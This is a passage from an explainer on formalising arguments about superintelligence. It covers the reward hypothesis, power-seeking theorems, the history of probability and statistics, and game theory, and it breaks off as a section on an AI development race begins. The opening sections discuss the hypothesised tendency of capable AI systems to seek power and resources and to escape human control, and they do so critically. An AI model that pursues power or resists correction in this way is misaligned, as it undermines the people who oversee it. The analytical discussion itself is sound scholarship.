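# Formalising debates about superintelligence in mathematics and computer science

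## What does it mean to put an argument about superintelligence into mathematics?

Superintelligence means a system that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades, mostly in ordinary prose, about how such a system would behave, and four claims recur. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals. The uncontrollability claim is that people could not reliably constrain or correct a system far more capable than themselves. The intelligence explosion is a predicted process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until they far exceed human ability.

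Claims about superintelligence are often ambiguous in prose, because words such as "goal", "power" and "control" have several meanings. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the usual worry as the idea that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and hence will pursue it. This combines two claims, that power would be useful to these agents and that they will pursue it, and the second does not follow from the first. A master key to the city would be useful to almost anyone, but hardly anyone tries to get one. Formalisation is meant to prevent such errors by replacing an informal claim with stated definitions and assumptions from which anyone can prove or compute conclusions.

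In September 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute for work of this kind, as Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai have founded another institute, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI).

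### Definitions, model, result, bridge

Suppose someone claims that a patient machine will give up a small gain now for a larger gain later. To formalise this claim, we need definitions that turn "patient" and "gain" into quantities. We also need a model, a simplified world with a fixed list of situations and moves in which those quantities have values. We can then derive a result within the model, such as that every machine with patience above some threshold waits for the larger gain. To apply this result to an actual machine, we need bridge principles, which are assumptions that link quantities in the model to things in the world. Here they would include the assumptions that this machine has patience above the threshold and that it behaves as the machines in the model do.

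Definitions can help a debate even before anyone proves anything. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both pioneers of neural networks, but Hinton believes that today's language models are intelligent and understand language as people do, while LeCun has said that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) attributes this disagreement to the use of one word, "intelligence", for several properties, including performance, reasoning and efficiency, and suggests that a separate word for each would make the disagreement easier to untangle. Nguyen thinks clearer concepts make disagreements more precise but don't end them.

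A referee or a proof-checking program can verify that a result follows from the definitions and the model. A bridge principle is an empirical or philosophical claim, so it can't be checked this way, and it can be false even if the theorem is true.

### The basic model of an agent

Much of the formal work on superintelligence starts with a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any past information that affects what happens next. A reward function assigns a number to each state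 or step, and in the model the agent maximises the sum of these numbers.

If the agent runs forever, that sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ (gamma), the discount rate, is at least 0 and less than 1. The weighted sum is called the discounted return. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

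One example is a delivery robot with three states: at the depot, at a shop and at a farm. It has a choice only at the depot. It gets a reward of 1 when it delivers to the shop and a reward of 2 when it returns to the depot from the farm. The other legs earn no reward. Each leg takes one time step, and the robot keeps making rounds forever.

The policy "always the shop" yields rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After two steps the robot is back where it started, so the policy's discounted return *V* satisfies *V* = 1 + γ·0 + γ²*V*, which gives *V* = 1/(1 − γ²). The policy "always the farm" yields 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and the same reasoning gives a return of 2γ/(1 − γ²).

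| Discount rate γ | Always the shop | Always the farm | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.53 | shop |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | tie |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | farm |

The two formulas have the same denominator, so the farm has the higher value exactly when 2γ is greater than 1. The roads and the payments are the same in every row, so only the discount rate changes the choice.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the farmer fails to pay one time in four, a farm trip brings in ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5 on average, and the threshold for γ rises from ½ to ⅔. Unlike a reward, which applies to a single step, a utility applies to a whole outcome. A discounted return is therefore one kind of utility, where the outcome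 is an entire history.

The theorem about the robot shows that, in this model with reliable payment, an agent that maximises discounted return always goes to the farm if γ exceeds ½. A real robot might not. Training it on the payments may have produced a machine that heads for the nearest door, because that earned well enough during training. The road to the farm may drain the battery, which the three-state model leaves out. We would also have to work out what γ corresponds to in the actual machine. If the model fails to match the robot in any of these ways, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't settle where the robot will go.

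Thorstad argues that the existing theorems about power-seeking do not establish the version of instrumental convergence that the argument for existential risk from superintelligence needs. Connecting a formal argument to a real AI system is also difficult. Nguyen grants that a neural network is already fully specified in mathematics and code, but attributes the difficulty to how hard networks are to understand. A large network can have trillions of parameters, and none of them is labelled "goal" or "discount rate".

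### Can a reward express every goal?

The robot's goal was given as a list of rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to formalise this hypothesis phrase by phrase, and their paper is an unusually complete example of the method.

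"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" starts with the interpretation and keeps it separate from the mathematics. It assumes that a goal is a preference ordering over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over histories. A policy serves the goal at least as well as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery over histories it produces ranks at least as high. A goal can be "well thought of" as maximising reward if some reward function, with a discount rate that may vary from step to step, ranks all policies exactly as the goal does.

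Then come the axioms. Four of them are the classical conditions on rational preference from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one ranks higher or they tie.
- **Transitivity:** there are no cycles.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the order unchanged. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between apple and chocolate to a flip of the same coin between banana and chocolate.
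- **Continuity:** for any three ranked options, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Given a utility function, we can always define the reward for a step as the utility that step adds to the history so far, but computing it may require a memory of everything that has happened. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, as the robot's payments do, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step *t* in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(*t*), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on *t*. In symbols, *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),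 where *r*(*t*) is the reward for step *t* and *t*·*h* is the history *h* with *t* in front of it. The calculation of the robot's return follows this pattern.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference ordering satisfies the five axioms if and only if a reward function and a discount function of this kind exist. The theorem is about as secure as theorems get, because there is a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They specify exactly what goals must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold, but do not call the hypothesis true or false.

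Each item on the list is open to challenge. Anyone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be ranked, which is different from being indifferent between them, has reason to doubt completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a designer who writes a goal as a reward has already excluded values that cannot be compared or that have no common measure.

Goals that come with a limit can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest earnings possible, provided that its average safety score stays at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0. Plan B earns 4 with a safety score of −1, which breaks the limit, so the company prefers A. Now let a fair coin decide between each of these plans and plan C, which earns 0 with a safety score of +1. The mixture of A and C earns 0.5 on average. The mixture of B and C earns 2, with an average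 safety score of exactly 0. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract case with this structure. It can be taken as a reason to reject the company's goal or to reject the axiom, and the theorem doesn't settle which.

Psychologists including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that human choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuit of it. This seems a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves open whether human goals satisfy the axioms.

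Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goal" means. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) compares two readings. If a goal is a fixed rule of behaviour, with no randomness and no memory, the hypothesis is true and easy to prove, since it is enough to give the agent +1 whenever it follows the rule and −1 whenever it does not. If a goal is a rational preference ordering, which also grades how good any two behaviours are relative to each other, an expected sum of rewards may not be enough to represent it, and the agent may need an additional signal that multiplies rewards. Under the first reading, even a thermostat that follows a fixed rule counts as maximising a reward, so we could infer nothing about what a superintelligence will do from the fact that it maximises some reward.

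### The path from philosophy to engineering

The main concern in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a short essay from 2013, is how much is lost in a translation into mathematics. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that was early to work on the safety of superintelligent AI. Its essay describes how philosophers can clarify a hard question, someone can then find the mathematics for it, and engineers can build on that mathematics.

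Causality is an example. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and some argued that it was impossible, or possible only through experiment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that observation alone is sometimes enough, because different causal structures can produce different patterns of dependence. Suppose two coins are tossed and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses where the bell rang, a tail on one guarantees a head on the other. In the same way, causes that are unrelated overall become related among the cases where their common effect occurred. If instead A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are related overall but become unrelated among cases with the same B. Pearl drew such structures as graphs with arrows from cause to effect, and engineers then wrote software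 that infers causal relations from observations in seconds.

Software that infers causal graphs from data has bridge principles of its own. It typically assumes that variables with no statistical dependence have no causal connection, so it will produce a wrong graph when two influences cancel exactly. Some different graphs also produce identical statistical patterns. For example, a chain from A to C can't be distinguished from a chain from C to A, which is one reason the method works only sometimes.

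MIRI wrote that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much less skilled at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". MIRI considered one of its own problems, what people want from a benevolent AI, to be still philosophy. Another was how an AI could rewrite itself and remain stable. Toy versions of two parts of that problem were already mathematics, but MIRI said the aim was further insight and that nobody should consider those parts solved.

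The cautionary case is Solomonoff induction, a scheme for predicting how a sequence will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Some sophisticated thinkers had claimed that this solves the problem of inductive inference, which is how past cases can justify beliefs about new ones. MIRI held that it falls short, for "relatively subtle reasons" that the essay does not give. The scheme also falls short as engineering, because no computer can run it exactly, and by 2013 engineers had approximations only for very limited uses. MIRI borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline" to describe the situation, because it thought that philosophical mistakes of this sort could be fatal once people build a self-improving AI.

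One success over several centuries is weak evidence for a general path, and even the history of causality is less tidy than the essay suggests. A commenter under MIRI's essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the biologist Sewall Wright had already formalised the problem, and basically solved it, for the special case in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus bell-shaped noise. Wright did this around 1920 while studying heredity in guinea pigs, about seventy years before the breakthrough the essay describes.

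## How did probability and statistics become mathematical, and what stayed in dispute?

Probability became mathematical earlier than causality did, and its history is better documented. The theory grew out of questions about fair bets and got its present axioms in 1933, but people still disagree about what a probability is.

### The problem of points

Two players each stake 32 coins on a game of chance, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when one of them leads 2 to 1. How can they divide the money fairly?

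The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli, in a textbook of 1494, divided such stakes in proportion to the rounds each player had won, giving the leader 42⅔ coins and the other player 21⅓. The short biography *Fra Luca del Borgo, Pacioli* notes that this rule ignores how many rounds it takes to win the game. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in 1556 that, under this rule, a player who had won one round to none would take everything. His own rule, according to *Niccoló Tartaglia*, gave the leader his stake back plus a share of the other stake proportional to the lead. He offered it with some reservation because he thought the question was for judges rather than mathematicians.

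The Chevalier de Méré, a gambler, later put the problem to Blaise Pascal, who discussed it with Pierre de Fermat in the letters of 1654 that *Fermat and Pascal on Probability* prints in English. With the score at 2 to 1, Pascal considered the next round. If the leader wins it, he gets all 64 coins. If he loses it, the score is 2 to 2 and each player should get 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of winning the other 32, so he should take 32 + 16 = 48 and leave 16. The same reasoning gives the shares at earlier scores. At 2 to 0, the next round would make the leader's share either 64 or 48, so he should get the average, 56. At 1 to 0, it would make his share either 56 or 32, so he should get 44.

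| Score | Wins needed | Leader's share: Pacioli | Tartaglia | Pascal and Fermat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 3 | 64 | 42.7 | 44 |
| 2–1 | 3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 48 |
| 99–98 | 100 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 48 |

A player who leads 99 to 98 in a game to 100 needs one more win and the opponent needs two, just as when a player leads 2 to 1 in a game to three. The older rules treat the 99 to 98 lead as almost a tie.

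Fermat counted cases instead. At 2 to 1, two more rounds will settle the game, and they can go four ways. The leader wins in three of the four, so he should get ¾ of 64, which is again 48. The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that the game might end after one round, so it was wrong to count rounds that nobody would play. Pascal answered that playing the extra round would not change who had won.

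With three players the two methods seemed to disagree. Suppose the first player needs one more win and the others need two each. The game then takes at most three more rounds, which can go 27 ways. Pascal thought Fermat's method divided the stake whenever two players reached their targets within the three rounds, which would give the first player 16 coins out of 27. His own method gave 17. Fermat replied that only the first player to reach his target wins, whatever happens in later rounds, so the right division was 17, 5 and 5. He then reached the same answer without counting rounds after the game had been won. The first player wins in the first round with chance 1/3, in the second with chance 2/9 and in the third with chance 2/27, which add up to 17/27.

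There were good reasons for the new answer to prevail. It depends on what the players could still win, and two quite different methods lead to it. But it replaced Tartaglia's question with a narrower one by assuming that a fair share is the average of what a player stands to receive. Someone who thinks that rounds already won deserve their own reward can reject that assumption without making a mathematical mistake.

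The survey *The Division of Stakes or The Problem of Points* dates the proper beginning of probability theory to these letters, though it also reports that the problem appears in Italian manuscripts at least a century before the first printed version. Norton (2022), in *Chance Combinatorics*, thinks the letters are overrated. In his account, they applied known methods to a known problem, though better than anyone had before, and owe much of their fame to later praise from Pierre-Simon Laplace. They count equal chances and work out fair shares of a stake, but contain no probabilities in the modern sense. This theory served gamblers well, but it had no precise link to frequencies and no way to compare chances across different games. In 1693 Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton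 worked out a fair wager for each throw and compared the wagers, whereas we would compare three probabilities.

Jacob Bernoulli linked probability to frequencies in a book published in 1713. He proved that in a long enough run of independent trials, the frequency of an event is very probably close to its probability, a result now called the law of large numbers. He hoped to apply it beyond dice, to diseases, weather and crime. For example, he wrote that if 200 of 300 men like a man called Titius died within ten years, there are about twice as many cases in which Titius dies in that time as cases in which he survives.

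### What "at random" means

*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) describes the classical definition of probability that held for the next two centuries. The probability of an event is the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. When there are infinitely many cases, we compare lengths or areas instead of counting.

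In the late 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how much this definition leaves the reader to decide. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and asked how likely a chord drawn at random is to be longer than the triangle's sides.

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end at random on the circle. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if it ends in the arc opposite. The answer is 1/3.
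- Choose a radius, and then choose a point on it at random for the chord to cross at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if that point lies in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

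Each calculation uses the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat cases as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle doesn't specify whether the cases are endpoints, distances or midpoints. Bertrand gave three answers, but *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with its formal version of the principle.

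People still dispute whether Bertrand's problem has a single answer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that it does, because indifference should extend to everything the question leaves unstated, such as the size and position of the circle. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) replies that all three classical answers follow from the same symmetries Jaynes used. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends a unique answer, but only after making the phrase "at random" unambiguous and applying indifference at the level where the random choice happens. That seems to concede the main point, that the wording of the question does not determine the distribution. Theorems about what "most" goals would lead an agent to do need a distribution over goals, so they have the same problem.

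### Kolmogorov's axioms

In 1933, Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms of probability that mathematicians now use. They concern a set *E* of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of *E*, called events.

1. If *A* and *B* are events, so are "*A* or *B*", "*A* and *B*" and "*A* but not *B*".
2. The whole set *E* is an event.
3. Every event *A* has a probability *P*(*A*), which is a number no smaller than 0.
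4. *P*(*E*) = 1.
5. If *A* and *B* cannot both happen, *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*).
6. If each event in an endless sequence lies inside the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities approach 0.

The sixth axiom matters only when there are infinitely many events. Kolmogorov called adopting it an arbitrary restriction that had proved expedient, and he did not claim that experience supports it.

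The axioms deal with Bertrand's chord problem by making no mention of equally likely cases. Each of his three procedures defines a different *P* that satisfies every axiom. The question has an answer only once *P* is stated, and that answer is unique.

The axioms also clarified another of Bertrand's puzzles. Bertrand asked how likely it is that two points chosen at random on a sphere lie within a sixth of a degree of each other. Comparing areas, he got about 2 in a million. When he instead treated the great circle through both points as known and compared arcs along it, he got about 9 in 10,000. Émile Borel traced the error to the second method. A thin bundle of great circles through the first point is narrower near that point than farther away, so equal arcs do not have equal chances of containing the second point. Kolmogorov stated formally that a probability conditional on an event of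 probability zero, such as hitting one exact circle, has no meaning until we say which family of circles that circle belongs to.

The axioms leave open what *P* measures. Shafer and Vovk stress that Kolmogorov did address this question, in two pages that set out two principles. The first is that if we repeat the same conditions many times, we can be practically certain that an event's frequency will be close to its probability. The second is that if an event has a very small probability, we can be practically certain that it will not happen on a single trial. Historians call the second Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, and Paul Lévy held that it was the only bridge between probability theory and reality. Cournot's principle is a bridge principle in the sense of the previous section, because no theorem could establish it.

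German critics answered that improbable things do happen. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability below one in a million, the level Borel considered negligible on the human scale, yet every 20 tosses produce one of these sequences. Careful versions of Cournot's principle therefore cover only events we single out in advance.

Kolmogorov held that a probability needs conditions that can recur. He wrote in 1951 that the existence of a definite probability is a hypothesis to check in each case. His reading excludes many single events, including an AI catastrophe, for which people nevertheless offer percentages. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti instead took a probability to be a person's degree of belief. A betting argument connects degrees of belief to the axioms. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a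 dollar if it doesn't, will pay $1.20 to collect $1. Beliefs that obey the rule of addition avoid this sure loss. But the rule allows 90% for rain as readily as 10%, so two people can both satisfy it and disagree about almost everything. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, and Karl Popper took it to be a physical tendency of a set-up. Norton observes that each of these traditions still has followers, and he takes this to suggest that none is fully satisfactory.

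The choice matters most for prior probabilities, the ones we assign before seeing the data. For a hypothesis *H* and data *D*, Bayes' theorem is *P*(*H* given *D*) = *P*(*D* given *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*). It follows from the definition of conditional probability and gives a rule for revising *P*(*H*), but it doesn't determine the starting value. Laplace and his followers often relied on indifference to set that value. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* says that paradoxes like Bertrand's cast doubt on Bayesian methods at the end of the nineteenth century and made a method without explicit priors look attractive.

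### Two tests of one drug

Ronald Fisher, the leading British statistician of the 1920s, wanted to draw conclusions from experiments without a prior. So did Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, but their test answers a different question from Fisher's.

Suppose that half of all patients recover from some illness untreated. A doctor gives a new drug to 20 patients, and 15 recover.

Fisher's significance test, which he popularised in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), needs a single hypothesis, called the null hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, so each patient recovers with probability ½, independently of the others. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of recovery, 21,700 contain at least 15 recoveries, so the *p*-value is 0.021.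 Either something rare has happened or the null hypothesis is false, and the smaller the *p*-value, the stronger the evidence against the null hypothesis. Fisher suggested 0.05 as a convenient level for taking a result seriously. A larger *p*-value does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), also required a second hypothesis, such as that the drug raises the recovery rate to 80%. Before the trial, the doctor fixes a rule such as "adopt the drug if at least 15 patients recover". Following the rule can lead to a type I error, which is adopting a useless drug, or a type II error, which is rejecting one that works.

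| Adopt the drug if at least | Type I error rate | Type II error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 recover | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 15 recover | 2.1% | 19.6% |
| 16 recover | 0.6% | 37.0% |

With 20 patients, the doctor can lower one error rate only by raising the other. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rules reject the first hypothesis when the probability of the data under the second hypothesis, divided by their probability under the first, is high enough. No other rule with the same type I error rate has a lower type II error rate. In the example, each recovery multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the best rules reject the first hypothesis when the number of recoveries reaches a cut-off.

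If the doctor chooses 15 as the cut-off, the result counts against the null hypothesis under both tests, but its meaning differs. Had 18 patients recovered, Fisher's *p*-value would have fallen to 0.0002, indicating much stronger evidence. For Neyman and Pearson, the verdict and the error rates would have been the same, because the error rates are properties of the rule, not of this particular trial. With 14 recoveries, Fisher would report a *p*-value of 0.058 and perhaps suggest a larger trial. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the doctor would turn the drug down, although 14 recoveries are about three times as probable if the drug works as if it does nothing. Neyman called such a verdict inductive behaviour, meaning that to accept a hypothesis was to act as though it were true, with a known limit on how often this goes wrong.

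The quarrel became bitter in 1935, after Neyman criticised Fisher's methods for agricultural trials at a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society. Fisher argued in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955) that fixed rules with long-run error rates suit a factory that inspects batches of goods, but that a scientist wants to learn from one experiment and usually can't list the alternatives beforehand. Neyman mainly complained that without an alternative we can't say which results count as extreme. If harm counts as well as benefit, 5 recoveries or fewer are as extreme as 15 or more, and the *p*-value doubles to 0.041. Both objections seem largely right. Fisher's test leaves an important choice to judgement, and the Neyman-Pearson test gives little indication of how strongly these 15 recoveries support the drug.

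Cournot's principle would have given Fisher's reasoning a foundation. Under this principle, probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out improbable events that we name in advance, so we may reject a hypothesis when such an event happens. Some statisticians argued for this foundation around 1950, but Shafer and Vovk report that Neyman found the idea incomprehensible.

### The textbook blend

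Students seldom heard about the quarrel. From the 1940s onwards, textbooks in psychology and other fields taught a single procedure that combined the two tests. The researcher states a null hypothesis but no specific alternative, as in Fisher's test, rejects it at a fixed 5% level, as Neyman and Pearson would, and then reports the *p*-value as a measure of evidence, as Fisher would. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Mindless Statistics*, calls this the "null ritual" and points out that neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson would have approved of it.

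The most common mistake is to read a *p*-value of 0.021 as a 2.1% probability that the drug does nothing. Suppose that one in ten of the drugs that doctors test works as well as it would under the 80% hypothesis, and the rest do nothing. Of 1,000 drugs, 100 work, and doctors who use the rule with a cut-off of 15 adopt about 80 of them, along with about 19 of the 900 useless ones. So 19% of the adopted drugs are useless, and if only one drug in a hundred works, the figure rises to 72%. The tests can be run without priors, but most readers want to know how likely it is that the drug does nothing, and calculating that requires a prior. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, showed six false statements about a *p*-value to people in German psychology departments. Every student accepted at least one of them as true, and so did 80% of the people who taught research methods.

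The blend also made it easy to choose a test after looking at the data. A doctor who measures 14 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug has about an even chance of finding at least one *p*-value below 0.05. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers who took four common liberties, such as adding participants after a disappointing result. Together, these raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 61%. Such choices break the assumptions that connect the theorems of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson to an experiment. The theorems remain true, but a reader can't tell from a *p*-value alone whether their assumptions were met.

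### From the letters to the axioms

Kolmogorov's book appeared 279 years after the letters of Pascal and Fermat, and mathematicians were slow to adopt its axioms. Mark Kac, then a student in the Polish city of Lwów, remembered that the book's abstractness frightened him away. At a conference in Geneva in 1937, the foundational debate was still about a rival system by Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a limiting frequency in an infinite, irregular sequence. Kolmogorov's axioms became dominant only after the Second World War, once younger mathematicians had repaired the axioms' shortcomings. Joseph Doob gave the standard treatment of random processes in 1953.

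This delay did little harm to gamblers, who could calculate fair bets without knowing what a probability was. That suggests a field can prove useful results before it agrees on its foundations. But dice were an unusually easy subject. As Norton points out, people had made them so that each face had the same chance, and the meaning of a chance became contentious when Bernoulli and others applied the theory to subjects where nobody had made the chances equal.

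The axioms also owed much of their authority to earlier work. Shafer and Vovk describe Kolmogorov's book as a synthesis with little new mathematics. He could say that nothing more was needed because he and others had already proved the major theorems the axioms had to support. Rival formalisations show that a precise definition can still fail. Von Mises meant his definition of sequences to exclude successful betting systems. Mathematicians eventually made the sequences rigorous, but Jean Ville showed that a gambler could still beat some of them by varying the size of the bets.

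Kolmogorov complained in 1963 that his axioms had been so successful as mathematics that many mathematicians no longer cared how probability theory applies to anything. Doob declined to discuss what probability statements mean and left that to the people who use them. Philosophers took Kolmogorov's work for pure mathematics and overlooked the two pages in which he related it to experience.

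## What did precise definitions do for game theory and cryptography?

In a contest, a player's best move depends on what the opponent will do, which in turn depends on what the opponent expects. Game theory is an attempt to define what "best" can mean under those conditions. John von Neumann proved its first general theorem in 1928, for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

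### The minimax theorem

In a penalty kick, the kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right, as seen from behind the kicker. Suppose the chances of a goal are as follows.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 80% |
| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 70% |

A kicker who always shoots right scores at least 70% of the time, and a keeper who always dives right concedes at most 80% of the time. Where the scoring rate falls between those figures depends on which player better predicts the other's choice.

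The gap closes when both players randomise. If the kicker shoots left 40% of the time, the chance of a goal is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74% when the keeper dives left and 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74% when the keeper dives right. A keeper who dives left 20% of the time concedes a goal 74% of the time, wherever the kicker shoots. So 74% is both the highest chance of scoring the kicker can guarantee and the lowest the keeper can hold the kicker to.

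Von Neumann's minimax theorem proved that these two numbers are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. If *p* and *q* are the players' probabilities and *V* is the first player's average payoff, then max over *p* of min over *q* of *V*(*p*, *q*) equals min over *q* of max over *p* of *V*(*p*, *q*). Émile Borel had described random strategies a few years earlier, but he suspected that the two numbers would differ in larger games.

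### Nash equilibrium and the RAND experiment

In most conflicts both sides can lose, so most conflicts are not zero-sum. In 1950 John Nash proposed a definition of equilibrium that covers them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one if players may randomise.

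In January 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried the idea on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The colleagues were Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department. The table shows their payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
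|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Alchian and Williams each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Albert Tucker soon added a story about two prisoners, and the game became known as the prisoner's dilemma.

Alchian and Williams played 100 rounds. Alchian cooperated in 68 and Williams in 78. They both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65. If both had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. In the notes he kept during play, Williams compared teaching Alchian to cooperate with toilet-training a child.

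Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that equilibrium does not describe how people behave. Nash objected that they had tested a different game. A hundred rounds between the same two people make one long game, in which each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. In theory the players should still defect throughout. Nothing follows round 100, so they should defect then, which leaves no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. But Nash pointed out that cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting for good, comes very close to equilibrium. If the game has no known end and players discount later rounds, this plan can be a true equilibrium. With discount rate γ, Williams gets 1/(1 − γ) by cooperating forever and 2 + ½γ/(1 − γ) by defecting now, so cooperating is at least as good for him if γ is at least ⅔. For Alchian the threshold is ½.

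Nash's objection seems right, though he also remarked on how inefficiently the two players had collected their rewards. An experiment with one pair playing for pennies couldn't have settled much anyway.

### What the nuclear strategists left out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling applied this kind of reasoning to surprise attack. Suppose that each of two countries gets 0 from peace, loses 100 if it is struck first, and loses 60 if it attacks, because the other side hits back. A country that puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting, so it attacks if *p* is above 0.6. It is an equilibrium for both countries to wait and also for both to attack, and fear alone can move them from one to the other. If both sides now hide their missiles in submarines, retaliation is more certain, so an attacker loses, say, 95, and the threshold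 rises to 0.95. Schelling concluded that each side should want the other's missiles to be safe from attack, which few people would have guessed from a discussion in prose.

It is unclear how much the mathematics itself contributed. Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, thought the refinements of game theory mattered less than its constant reminder that an opponent reacts. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on the prisoner's dilemma, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists left moral questions out of their calculations and assigned payoffs they had no way of measuring. His objection to the payoffs also applies to the 60 and the 100 above.

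The models also treat a country as one player who chooses deliberately. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Duluth shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases, and faulty wiring at one in Wisconsin triggered the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A payoff table can't represent this event because nobody had chosen a strategy.

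### A race between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses Nash equilibrium to study developers who trade safety for speed. Its model has four main variables.

- ***n*** is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
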